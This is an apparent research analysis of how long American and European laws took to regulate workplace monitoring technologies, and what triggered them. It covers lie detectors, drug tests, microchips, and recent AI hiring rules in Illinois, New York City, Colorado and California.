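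The article named no device, so it covered email and GPS as soon as they came into use. Going by American adoption dates, the Italian rule came at least 10 years before email monitoring and 18 before satellite tracking. But Italian employers did not know exactly what it required. The privacy authority issued guidelines on email in 2007, and the labour inspectorate did not explain until 2016 that vehicle trackers normally need an agreement. Dickinson describes a similar problem with the US Copyright Act of 1976, whose technology-neutral wording did not prevent disputes over home video recorders and streaming.

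Italy later loosened the rule. Courts allowed hidden monitoring to catch some kinds of misconduct, and a 2015 reform exempted work tools and attendance systems from the agreement requirement. Employers may now use lawfully collected data for any employment purpose, including dismissal, if they have properly told workers about the monitoring and follow data protection law. After 45 years, the restriction on use had become closer to a notice requirement for the tools workers use.

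American states have also legislated early, notably on microchips implanted under the skin. The Food and Drug Administration approved the chips for medical records in 2004, and Wisconsin barred employers from requiring them in 2006. Eleven years later, a Wisconsin company, Three Square Market, became one of the first American employers to offer them, for opening doors and using the vending machine. The law allowed this because the chips were voluntary.

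In 2026, Washington became the 14th state to bar employers from requiring microchip implants. According to Gioino (2026), in *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers*, no American company requires the chips, and the bill met no opposition in committee hearings. Joel McEntire, a state representative, objected that there was "no injury, no case" to justify it, and that it went too far in forbidding managers even to raise the subject. Nevada also bans voluntary chips, and Alabama makes violations a felony, according to Washington State Standard's *Businesses can’t require microchip implants for workers under new Washington law* (2026). Acting this early was easy partly because no employer had anything to lose.

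Maryland acted almost as early on social media passwords. The issue surfaced there in April 2011 (IAPP, 2012). *New Laws May Restrict Employers from Requesting Social Media Account Log-Ins* (Goodwin, 2012) recounts how news reports revealed that the state's corrections department had asked job applicants for their Facebook logins. Governor Martin O'Malley signed the first state ban on May 2, 2012 (Borman, *Maryland's Social Networking Law*, 2014). This 13-month lag is measured from publicity rather than adoption, and some employers had probably been asking for logins for longer. Members of Congress introduced a national ban the same year, but it did not pass.

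The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015) explains that the federal act bars employers from using genetic information in hiring, firing, assignments and promotions. North Carolina had protected workers who carry the sickle-cell or haemoglobin C trait since 1975, in a statute that CounselStack reproduces, though employers could still dismiss carriers for cause. The federal act came 33 years after the first state acted, and was early only in the sense that employers seem never to have tested genes on anything like the scale of drug tests.

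Adding these American cases changes the state figures a lot and the national ones very little. State lags of minus 11 years for chips and 1 year for passwords lower the median from 20.5 years to 11.5. Nationally, chips add 9 technology-years without a limit and passwords add 15. Genetic testing adds one limit and 33 years, if counted from the North Carolina statute. These additions raise the national rate from 0.67 to 0.84 percent a year, or 3 limits in 357 technology-years. Adding honesty tests, to correct the opposite bias, lowers it to 0.76.

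### Credit checks, schedules and warehouse quotas

The three practices below fall between chips and email monitoring in how quickly law followed them. None has a reliable adoption date, so they are not in the main table, but they show how a rule spreads from one government to others.

New York City's limit on employers' use of credit histories took effect in 2015. The state's limit, which tracks the city's, took effect on April 18, 2026, according to Fuchs in *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit*. Applicants elsewhere in the state therefore waited about 11 years longer than those in the city.

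Scheduling software lets shops and restaurants change shifts at short notice to match expected sales. San Francisco passed the first scheduling rules for private employers in November 2014. Nguyen's *Who Could Have Predicted?* describes how the idea then stalled until 2017, when four more cities and Oregon followed. The laws generally regulate schedules, not the software. The Economic Policy Institute's *Irregular work scheduling* lists about 740,000 covered workers across the six places, only 23,000 of them in San Francisco. It dates the San Francisco law to March 2016, probably because enforcement began then, 16 months after the law passed.

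Regulation came fastest for warehouse quotas. California enacted the first law in September 2021 because legislators believed that companies were using productivity tracking to speed up deliveries at workers' expense, according to McGuireWoods' *California Enacts New Law Targeting Warehouse Distribution Center Production Quotas* (2021). The law mainly requires warehouses to tell workers their quotas and what happens if they miss them. New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut have since followed, according to *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* by Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues. As these laws spread, they are starting to restrict how quotas are used. Connecticut's, in force since July 2026, also bars quotas that measure output over less than a full working day or that rest only on ranking workers against each other.

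The next table compares how quickly four kinds of law spread after the first state acted.

| Law | First state | States with the law | Further states per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse quotas | California, 2022 | 6 by mid-2026 | 1.1 |
| Limits on lie detectors | Massachusetts, 1959 | 22 by 1988 | 0.7 |
| Bans on required microchips | Wisconsin, 2006 | 14 by 2026 | 0.65 |
| Notice of electronic monitoring | Connecticut, 1998 | 3 by 2026 | 0.07 |

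These four cases give little support to the idea that state laws now spread faster in general. Lie detector limits spread about as fast as microchip bans did half a century later, and monitoring notice laws have barely spread. DellaVigna and Kim's average across hundreds of laws is better evidence of a general trend, but it is not a good guide to any one workplace law.

Studies of how laws spread also leave out the time before the first law, which is the part of the lag that matters most here. Mallinson and Jansa explain that these studies typically treat no state as at risk of adopting a law until the first state has passed it. For lie detectors, such a study would begin in 1959 and omit the previous 28 years.

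### Earlier estimates of the lag

Few people have tried to measure these lags across technologies. One attempt, a set of notes from June 2013 titled *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, separates regulatory delay, when the law is slow to permit something new, from regulatory lag, when the law is slow to restrain something already in use. It puts the lag at more than 5 years for high-frequency trading, more than 6 for self-driving cars and about 30 for computer hacking.

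All three figures depend on imprecise dates. Computers could trade at high frequency from 1998, but the practice was marginal until 2005. In June 2010, five weeks after a sudden market crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halt trading in a share when its price moves too far. The lag was therefore 12 years measured from 1998, or 5 measured from 2005. If those rules were too weak to count, the lag had not ended by 2013.

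The self-driving figure measures the time from a 2005 race between driverless vehicles to Nevada's 2011 law. But Google had sought that law, which was meant to let the cars onto the road. By the notes' definitions, the law ended a delay rather than a lag.

If hacking is dated from the people who tricked the telephone network in the mid-1960s, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act came about 20 years later, in 1986. Serious enforcement began around 1990. The lag reaches 30 years only if it is counted to the mid-1990s, when courts were still punishing hackers lightly. Dickinson considers the Act premature, so it can look late or early depending on whether the lag is measured for hackers or employees.

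Better data exist for one stage of the process, issuing the standard. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took between 15 months and 19 years to issue each standard it completed from 1981 to 2010, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, puts the average at 7 years and 9 months and says more than a quarter took over 10 years.

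Even this average is probably too low, because it leaves out standards that OSHA had started but not finished. At the time of the testimony, the agency had not issued a rule on explosive dust, nearly six years after federal investigators recommended one, and explosions had killed 19 more workers in the meantime. The average also excludes the years before an agency starts writing a rule. The trucking mandate took 22 years, nearly three times the OSHA average, and satellite tracking had already been on sale for seven years when that period began.

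## What triggered the laws that passed?

No single trigger explains the laws in the case histories. None of the six candidates was present for every law that passed, and each was at least partly present for one or more bills that failed. Accidents, scandals and court rulings come closest to distinguishing the laws that passed from the bills that failed. But comparing the 1988 lie detector law with the monitoring bills of the early 1990s suggests that winning over organized employers, which is not one of the six, mattered more. Only the lie detector law's sponsors did so.

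### Twelve laws and bills

A trigger is an event or pressure without which a law would probably not have passed when it did. If the same pressure was present when a similar bill failed, it cannot alone explain why the other passed, so the table compares seven measures that passed with five attempts that failed. A union campaign counts only if the unions wanted the measure.

| Measure | Accident or scandal | Evidence the technology fails | Labor campaign | State patchwork | Court ruling | Change in office |
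| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Limits that passed** | | | | | | |
| Telephone rules in the wiretap act (1968) | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| San Francisco drug-test ordinance (1985) | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No | Unclear |
| Federal lie detector act (1988) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Illinois biometric act (2008) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Limits that failed** | | | | | | |
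| Federal lie detector ban (1986) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Federal monitoring bills (1991–94) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| California email notice bills (1999–2001) | No | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Federal notice bill (2000) | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| **Mandates that passed** | | | | | | |
| Transport drug tests (1988) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Transport drug and alcohol tests (1991) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
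| Recorders in trucks (2012) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Mandates that failed** | | | | | | |
| Transport testing bills (1987–90) | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Several entries are open to dispute:

- **Wiretap act, court ruling:** In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down New York's eavesdropping law, and Congress wrote the 1968 act to meet the Court's standards.
- **Lie detector act, scandal:** The jury award against Rite-Aid came in 1984, too long before the act to count as its trigger.
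- **Lie detector act, patchwork:** More than 20 states limited the tests, but unions, not employers, wanted a national law, and the act left stricter state laws in force.
- **Lie detector act, change in office:** Democrats won the Senate in November 1986, although Orrin Hatch, a Republican, had already sponsored a ban while his own party controlled it.
- **Monitoring bills, scandal:** Northern Telecom had bugged a cafeteria telephone and hidden microphones in the sprinkler system of its Nashville plant, but the case seems to have drawn little attention outside the union campaign.
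- **Monitoring bills, evidence:** Researchers found that monitoring harmed workers' health, not that it failed to measure their work.
- **Monitoring bills, change in office:** From January 1993 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.
- **California bills, change in office:** Gray Davis became the state's first Democratic governor in 16 years in January 1999, then vetoed the bills.
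- **Transport testing bills, court ruling:** The ruling against the transit agency's drug tests came only in 1990, near the end of the period.

The table leaves out laws whose origins are poorly documented, such as Massachusetts's 1959 ban on lie detector tests and Connecticut's 1998 notice law. Laws that pass quietly produce few hearings or news stories, so omitting poorly documented laws probably makes triggers look more necessary than they are.

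An accident or scandal preceded five of the seven measures that passed but clearly preceded only one of the five that failed. Court rulings preceded three of the measures that passed. Labor campaigns backed one success and two failures, and a change in office came before one success and two failures. No case in the table clearly shows business demand for a single national rule to replace differing state rules, though this is a commonly predicted trigger for regulation.

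### The same people, a different result

The lie detector act and the monitoring bills make a good comparison because they had much in common. Pat Williams sponsored both in the House. Paul Simon, who led the Senate monitoring bill, was among the 12 original sponsors that the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources listed for the lie detector bill. Both had union support. For the monitoring bills, the working women's organization 9to5 opened a hotline in January 1989 to collect workers' stories, and the Communications Workers of America lobbied alongside it.

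Both campaigns also had research behind them. Congress had a review that found almost no evidence for polygraph screening tests. It also had a survey of telephone workers, by the Communications Workers and the University of Wisconsin, that supported the case against monitoring. The union's president, Morton Bahr, told a U.S. Senate hearing in September 1991 that 81 percent of monitored workers complained of depression, compared with 69 percent of the others. The figures for severe fatigue or exhaustion were 79 and 63 percent. The survey is weak evidence that monitoring caused these problems, because the monitored workers' jobs may have been harder in other ways.

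Even with a perfect health study, employers who gave up secret monitoring would still have lost an accurate record of what their staff did, whereas those who gave up polygraph screening lost a test that might not work. One airline estimated that adding one second to the average reservation call, for instance with a warning tone, would cost it $600,000 a year.

The sponsors also revised the two bills in opposite directions. They narrowed the lie detector bill until business associations that had opposed it endorsed it. Simon said in 1991 that his monitoring bill was not "written in concrete" and that amendments could meet most of the security industry's concerns. The 1991 version mainly required notice, though it also limited what data employers could collect and how they could use it. The 1993 versions went further by protecting long-serving staff from monitoring, and according to Anderson,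 security companies were still asking for a complete exemption.

The monitoring bill gained cosponsors but did not win over employers. The American Society for Industrial Security (1992), which represents security managers, sent every member of Congress a statement opposing it, and the National Association of Manufacturers and the airlines testified against it. Democrats had controlled Congress and the White House for nearly two years by the November 1994 elections, yet ProPublica lists no House action on the 1993 bill beyond a subcommittee's approval. The record therefore doesn't support the account in the ACLU's *Introduction to Electronic Monitoring in the Workplace*, which describes a bill from the early 1990s that "seemed acceptable to business and labor interests" and would probably have passed but for those elections.

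A lie detector bill failed in 1986 and another passed in 1988. Between those years, the evidence, the unions and the state laws hardly changed, but Democrats took the Senate and the sponsors made their concession to employers. Either change could explain the result, and comparing the two bills can't separate their effects. But the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' trade body, wrote that labor saw its chance in the 99th and 100th Congresses. Republicans still controlled the Senate in the 99th, which makes the change in Senate control a little less convincing as the cause. The association also had a reason to credit union lobbying, since the alternative was to credit the evidence against its members' work.

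### What twelve cases can show

The case for triggers is strongest when the two most promising columns are combined. An accident, a scandal or a court ruling preceded six of the seven measures that passed and, counting partial entries, two of the five that failed. If these events had no connection with passage, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Changing one disputed entry, the scandal in the monitoring bills, from "partly" to "no" lowers that figure to about 5 percent.

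Both figures make the result look stronger than it is. They are calculated as if someone chose the two columns before looking at the table and as if the rows were independent. But the 1986 and 1988 lie detector bills share a history, as do the failed transport testing bills and the act passed in 1991.

The number of failures also depends partly on which bills are counted. The table includes only one of the many lie detector bills that died before 1988, and adding the rest would give unions and scientific evidence dozens of failures each. The table can therefore show that none of the six triggers is enough by itself, but not how much each one helps.

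### Court rulings and the side that loses

Each court ruling in the table upset an arrangement that organized interests or regulators relied on, and a new law followed within about two years. The same thing happened after the Mt. Clemens ruling on unpaid minutes, which led Congress to loosen a rule, and after the Illinois ruling that counted every fingerprint scan as a separate violation, which led the state to do so.

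*The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006), a study of American workplace safety laws from 1869 to 1930, gives an older example. In 1902 Washington State's supreme court ruled that a worker who reported a dangerous fault and was sent back to work had not accepted the risk. Employers feared they would lose the accepted-risk defense altogether, so they helped pass a factory inspection act in 1903. The act made them liable for violations but also let them obtain certificates that their workplaces were safe, which some lower courts accepted as a defense. After the supreme court rejected that use of certificates, employers got the legislature in 1905 to change the duty to provide a "proper" safeguard to a duty to provide a "reasonable" one.

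Rulings against workers have prompted less legislation. The 2003 ruling that let Nationwide search an agent's email, for example, led to no new federal law. One explanation is that an employer facing a large liability knows how much it could lose, while millions of workers each lose a little privacy and few of them hear of the case.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is an influential account of why governments take up an issue when they do. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews about health and transport with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, and compiled 23 case histories. He described three largely separate streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and organized interests. In his account, a pressing problem or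 a political change opens a "policy window", an opportunity for action. An issue advances if an advocate joins the three streams before the window closes.

The lie detector act fits this account well. The 1983 review defined the problem, Hatch and Kennedy had a workable proposal, and control of the Senate had switched parties. Kingdon also stressed that policy windows can close quickly, which fits the decade after the monitoring bills failed.

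But the monitoring bills are a difficult case for Kingdon's theory. In 1993 there was research on the problem, the proposal was ready and a new administration had just taken office, yet the bill died. A defender of Kingdon could answer that the window was never open, because employer opposition and the fight over health-care reform belong to the politics stream. That may be right, but it relies on knowing the outcome, and a forecaster needs to recognize an open window before the vote.

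Kingdon's theory is also mainly about which issues get attention, not which bills pass. The monitoring bill got plenty of attention, including hearings in both chambers and many House cosponsors. It failed at the later stage, where opponents can stop a bill without persuading the public.

### Focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Events mattered most when an organized community was ready to use them. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over oil-spill law, while hurricanes, which had no comparable group of advocates, did much less to change what Congress discussed.

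The two rail accidents behind transport testing support his argument. The 1987 collision at Chase killed more people than the 1991 derailment at Union Square, but Congress acted quickly only after Union Square, by which time the Senate had already passed a testing bill several times.

Fishback's data give less support to the idea that disasters improve the law. He found that large accidents in coal-mining states had a small and statistically insignificant effect on the number of safety rules and on inspection spending. West Virginia revised its mining law in 1907 after a series of explosions, and mine operators played a major part in the drafting. After two more explosions, the legislature rejected every recommendation of the state's chief mine inspector.

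A disaster may also change the law more than it changes workplaces. After the Triangle Shirtwaist fire killed 146 garment workers in New York in 1911, the state reorganized its labor department and passed new fire rules. According to a 1916 newspaper editorial that Fishback cites, inspectors had since found 3,711 violations of the stairway rules, but only 246 owners had complied and the state had begun two prosecutions.

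Workplace monitoring rarely produces an event that fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because its harms are gradual and spread across many workplaces. The scandals that led to limits each had a company or a victim people could name: AT&T's locked listening rooms, a pregnant worker fired in San Francisco, and a bankrupt payment firm with a database of fingerprints.

### How laws spread between states

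Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry's 1990 study of state lotteries used a better method for testing causes than a table of twelve cases. Like the hazard rates in the comparison of lags, their method estimates the chance of adoption in a given year, and it let them test pressures inside a state and influence from outside it together. They found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if more of its neighbors had one, if its finances were poor and if it was an election year.

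Lotteries spread to neighboring states partly because a state loses revenue when its residents cross the border to buy tickets. But legislatures may hesitate to copy limits on employers for fear that businesses will move to a state without them. The Maryland job applicant who had to take a polygraph for a job in Virginia shows how easily an employer could use a border to avoid a limit. These problems might slow the spread of some limits, though 22 states had restricted lie detector tests before Congress acted.

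Bahr told senators that West Virginia had banned secret telephone monitoring about ten years earlier, and that its telephone company then ranked first in the Bell System in six of twelve measures of customer satisfaction. The ranking makes it hard to argue that good service depends on secret monitoring, though it doesn't prove that the ban improved service. Counting this law in the earlier comparison shortens the lag before a state limit on telephone monitoring from 92 years to about 75. That is still the longest of the six lags, so the median remains 20.5 years.

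But evidence from the states did not decide either debate, and Strom Thurmond treated the state lie detector laws as a reason for Congress to stay out. State bills could also fail after passing the legislature. InternetNews' *E-Privacy Measures Head to California Senate* reports that Debra Bowen wrote three email privacy bills, in 1999, 2000 and 2001, and that all were vetoed.

### How employers shape the laws that bind them

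Fishback tested two ways that large employers might influence regulation. They could obstruct it by delaying laws, narrowing them and underfunding inspectors, or they could support rules they already met so that smaller competitors had to bear new costs. He compared states by the average size of their factories and mines.

States with larger factories tended to pass laws earlier. Each additional worker per factory was associated with a 5.8 percent higher yearly chance that a state would create a labor bureau or similar body, and a 5.3 percent higher chance that it would adopt factory inspection. Both results are only weakly significant. They are consistent with large firms using the laws to burden their rivals, but also with reformers pushing hardest where factories were largest, and Fishback cannot fully separate the two explanations.

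In coal mining, unions affected when states passed their first safety laws, but mine size had no clear effect. A state with many more local coal unions than average (one standard deviation more) had a 40 to 47 percent higher chance of adopting a law in a given year. Large mine operators influenced regulation later. States with larger mines had somewhat fewer safety rules and spent 64 cents less per miner on inspection, in 1967 dollars, when many states spent only one or two dollars. The spending result is statistically stronger than the result for the number of rules.

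Employers used both strategies in the workplace technology cases. Large trucking fleets supported the mandate for electronic logs, while manufacturers and airlines obstructed the monitoring bills. Fishback suggests that coal operators resisted more effectively because one industry can organize more easily than many. The monitoring bills are a counterexample, since they affected almost every industry and several industries united to oppose them. Monitoring was probably so useful to so many businesses that no large group of employers would have gained from restricting it.

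Opponents of a law can succeed by delaying or weakening it, even if it passes. In *Legislating Privacy*, Regan (1995) argues that Congress was slow to legislate on computerized databases, wiretapping and polygraph tests, and that each compromise favored those with a stake in the technology. The wiretap act fits her argument because it let employers keep listening to business calls. The lie detector act fits less well because it banned most of the testing that employers did.

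### Accidents lead to mandates and scandals lead to limits

The "accident or scandal" column combines events with opposite effects. The fatal accidents at Chase and Union Square, which led to testing mandates, concerned something a worker had done and created demand to watch workers more closely. Each scandal that preceded a new limit concerned something an employer or company had done with the technology, such as misusing a recording or fingerprint, and created demand to watch workers less.

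Unions campaigned for limits on lie detectors and monitoring, but they also challenged the railroad drug-testing rule in court and helped hold up the transport testing bill in the House. Lie detectors became easier to restrict when reviewers found little evidence to support using them for screening, whereas the case for recorders in trucks rested on evidence that the paper logs they replaced had failed.

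Another advantage of mandates, already seen in trucking, was that regulators with authority over an industry could often act without waiting for Congress. Regulators ordered the 1988 drug tests while the transport testing bill was still stalled in the House.

A rule that requires monitoring can also make a later limit on monitoring harder to pass. Edward Merlis of the Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, told senators in 1991 that federal rules already required airlines to record cockpit conversations and track how long pilots flew, and that a general notice law would interfere with those duties. The monitoring bill's sponsors could have exempted legally required recording, but the airlines also objected to the bill's effect on ordinary reservation calls, which no safety rule required them to monitor secretly.

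## Which binding rules on workplace AI exist, and how long did they take?

Illinois passed the first American law on AI in hiring in August 2019, three to five years after large employers began buying such tools. Of the six older technologies, drug testing is the only one that a state may have limited as quickly. New York City, California, Colorado and Connecticut have since added rules, and several EU laws cover AI at work. But New York City's rule has had little visible effect, the EU has postponed its main duties to the end of 2027, and Colorado replaced its first act before any employer had to obey it.

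### When employers adopted AI

Amazon began building a program to score résumés in 2014, and dropped it after finding that it marked down women. In 2016 Unilever started screening applicants for junior jobs with computer games and recorded interviews that software analysed. Regular commercial use of AI in hiring therefore began around 2014 to 2016. It could arguably be dated earlier, because by the early 2000s retailers were using personality tests scored by software from a company called Unicru. Counting from Unicru, Illinois took more than 15 years to regulate it.

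In a 2022 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, about a quarter of American employers used automation or AI in personnel work, which included tasks other than hiring. The share of large employers using AI hiring tools probably passed a tenth between 2016 and 2022.

Software that manages existing staff is more widespread. A 2024 OECD survey of managers found that 90 percent of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. That count includes programs that only record working hours, so many of the tools are not AI.

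*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, November 2026) reports that 42 percent of surveyed small and mid-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management, which means software that helps managers organize staff or make decisions about them. The article's summary sets this figure beside the nearly half of employers who distrust AI for staffing decisions, which makes it look as if the 42 percent used it for those decisions. But the figure comes from a Eurobarometer poll, published by the European Commission on 14 October, that covers use for any purpose. The most common purpose was customer service, at 47 percent (EUbusiness, *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI*, 2026).

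The poll also found 36 percent using the tools to monitor performance and 30 percent using them for logistics, planning and scheduling. These are shares of the companies that use the tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Since 42 percent of surveyed companies use them, the figures come to about 15 and 13 percent of all companies surveyed. That is still enough to count as common use, and the poll left out the largest companies.

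Eurostat's figure for AI alone is lower. In 2025, 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten staff used AI, up from 8.1 percent in 2023, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

In the October poll, companies said that 2 percent of their decisions were fully automated, so a rule that applies only when no human takes part will miss nearly all of them.

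### Illinois asks for consent and New York City asks for an audit

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act took effect in January 2020. Before using AI to analyse a recorded interview, an employer must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get consent. Applicants can have the video deleted. The act is formally a use restriction, but, as with the state's biometric law, it works much like a notice rule because it doesn't require employers to offer another kind of interview. Unlike the biometric law, it specifies no penalty.

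New York City went further with Local Law 144, passed in late 2021. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the nation. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

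The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose it passes 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Since 1978, federal agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so the employer may keep using the tool once it has published the ratio. But rejected women could use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives the employer a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

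The city's rules make that decision easy because they cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human's conclusion. City officials twice postponed enforcement while they wrote those rules, moving the start from January to July 2023.

Few employers appear to comply. In early 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society reported that they had checked 391 employers in the city and found 18 with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. The others may not have used a tool the law covers, which an outsider can't tell. New York State's comptroller published better evidence in December 2025. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.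 The agency had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising if applicants don't know that software rejected them.

### Discrimination law reaches the software

Federal statutes from the 1960s forbid discrimination in hiring by any method, including AI. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used one of them against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. In another case, Derek Mobley says that screening software from Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He has persuaded a federal judge that a software vendor can be liable as the employer's agent, and in 2025 the judge let him pursue his age discrimination claims on behalf of other applicants over 40.

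Three states have written AI into their own discrimination law:

- Illinois passed HB 3773 in August 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, or from using postal codes as a stand-in for race. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for such decisions.
- California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations that took effect in October 2025. They confirm that biased automated decision systems can violate state law, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence, and require it to keep the systems' data for four years.
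- Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, signed on June 2, 2026, stops employers from answering a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system.

Connecticut passed its act on the third attempt, after broader AI bills failed in 2024 and 2025 in the face of opposition from Governor Ned Lamont. The act takes effect in stages, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The discrimination clause applied from October 1, 2026, as did a requirement to state in official notices of mass layoffs whether AI or other technological change was a cause. Employers do not have to make detailed disclosures about their hiring tools until October 1, 2027.

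These laws are easier to pass than a free-standing AI act because they extend a prohibition that employers already accept. As in other discrimination cases, workers still have difficulty getting evidence about the other applicants.

### The Colorado act that never took effect

Colorado's more ambitious AI act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024 and was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It covered important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and lending. Businesses that used AI for these decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess the system's effects every year and inform the people affected.

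Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it, and businesses disliked it. In August 2025 legislators met in special session, failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to stop the act. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then intervened and the court halted enforcement. On May 14, less than seven weeks before the act was due to start, Colorado repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189.

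The new act is narrower and relies mainly on disclosure. An employer must give notice that it uses a covered system and, if a decision goes against someone, explain in plain language what part the system played. That person can then correct wrong facts, though not the system's opinions or scores, and can ask for review by a trained human with power to overturn the decision.

The new act is due to apply from January 1, 2027. Mills reported in October that enforcement was still suspended because of the xAI case, but that case challenged the repealed act. Business groups and privacy lawyers continued to treat January 1 as the date the new act would apply. At a hearing on October 26, just over nine weeks before that date, the attorney general had only draft regulations. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on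 behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the rules became final. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber pointed out that this promise would not bind anyone later.

Colorado's legislators passed their law without winning over organized employers, who had been won over to the lie detector act but not to the monitoring bills. They set a start date more than 20 months away, then delayed it by another five. A long delay helps businesses prepare, but it also gives them time to campaign against the law before any workers have gained a benefit to defend. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, which suggests that opposition would have mattered even without the delay.

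### When does a score become a decision?

California's privacy agency has written rules for automated decisions that also start on January 1, 2027. In November 2020, voters told the state to write them, so they will have taken just over six years. An early draft covered software that substantially helped a human decide. After business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom objected, the agency limited the final version, approved in September 2025, to software that replaces or substantially replaces the human.

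*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' tests. California's rules exclude a system if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules cover a system if its output makes, guides or assists the decision, is more than a trivial factor in it, and affects the outcome.

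Suppose a supermarket chain receives 400 applications for one job. Software scores them all and discards the lowest 350. A manager reads the remaining 50 with their scores and picks someone.

| Rule | The 350 whom nobody read | The 49 whom the manager turned down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Not covered if the manager does a proper review |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Covered | Covered if the score affected the choice |
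| New York City's Local Law 144 | Covered | Probably not, unless the score outweighed everything else |

Even the 350 applicants get less protection from California's rules than the table suggests. Businesses must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human, but a hiring tool is exempt if it only assesses ability to do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. The applicants would still have a right to notice and to information about how the system treated them. California also exempts most companies with annual revenue below about $28 million, while Colorado has no exemption for small businesses.

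Colorado's wider test is harder to apply because someone has to determine whether the score influenced the manager. The draft regulations presume that it did if the manager saw the score and the decision agreed with it. The Chamber objects that a careful manager and an accurate tool will often agree, so the presumption "penalizes accuracy". That objection holds for any single decision, but an investigator can't observe a manager's reasoning. The draft also lets an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information, and only the employer is likely to have that evidence.

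### California vetoes a bill, then signs four

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to give notice of automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on those systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, objecting that its notice requirements would apply to even harmless tools.

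On September 30, 2026, the last day for acting on the year's bills, he signed a successor along with three related measures:

| Law | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| SB 947 | Bans employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight and corroborating evidence |
| SB 951 | Requires employers to tell workers when AI is behind a mass layoff, and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring |
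| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Bans AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems |

California statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year unless the bill sets another date, so none of the four applied to employers when Newsom signed them.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored all four bills, three of them jointly with the Teamsters. Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, said that companies had spent millions of dollars lobbying against the bills. Her claim comes from the winning side's press release, which names no companies and gives no breakdown of the spending. The changes to AB 1331 do suggest hard bargaining, since the version introduced in 2025 would also have kept surveillance tools out of break rooms and staff cafeterias.

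It is less clear why Newsom changed his mind. The same unions had backed SB 7, so their campaign cannot be the whole explanation. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that he criticized President Trump for not passing comprehensive federal AI regulations and left open a 2028 presidential run. He was also about to leave office. No accident or scandal seems to have preceded the signing. Newsom signed several other union-backed bills that September, some of which reserve particular jobs for humans.

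### Europe had a rule before it had the technology

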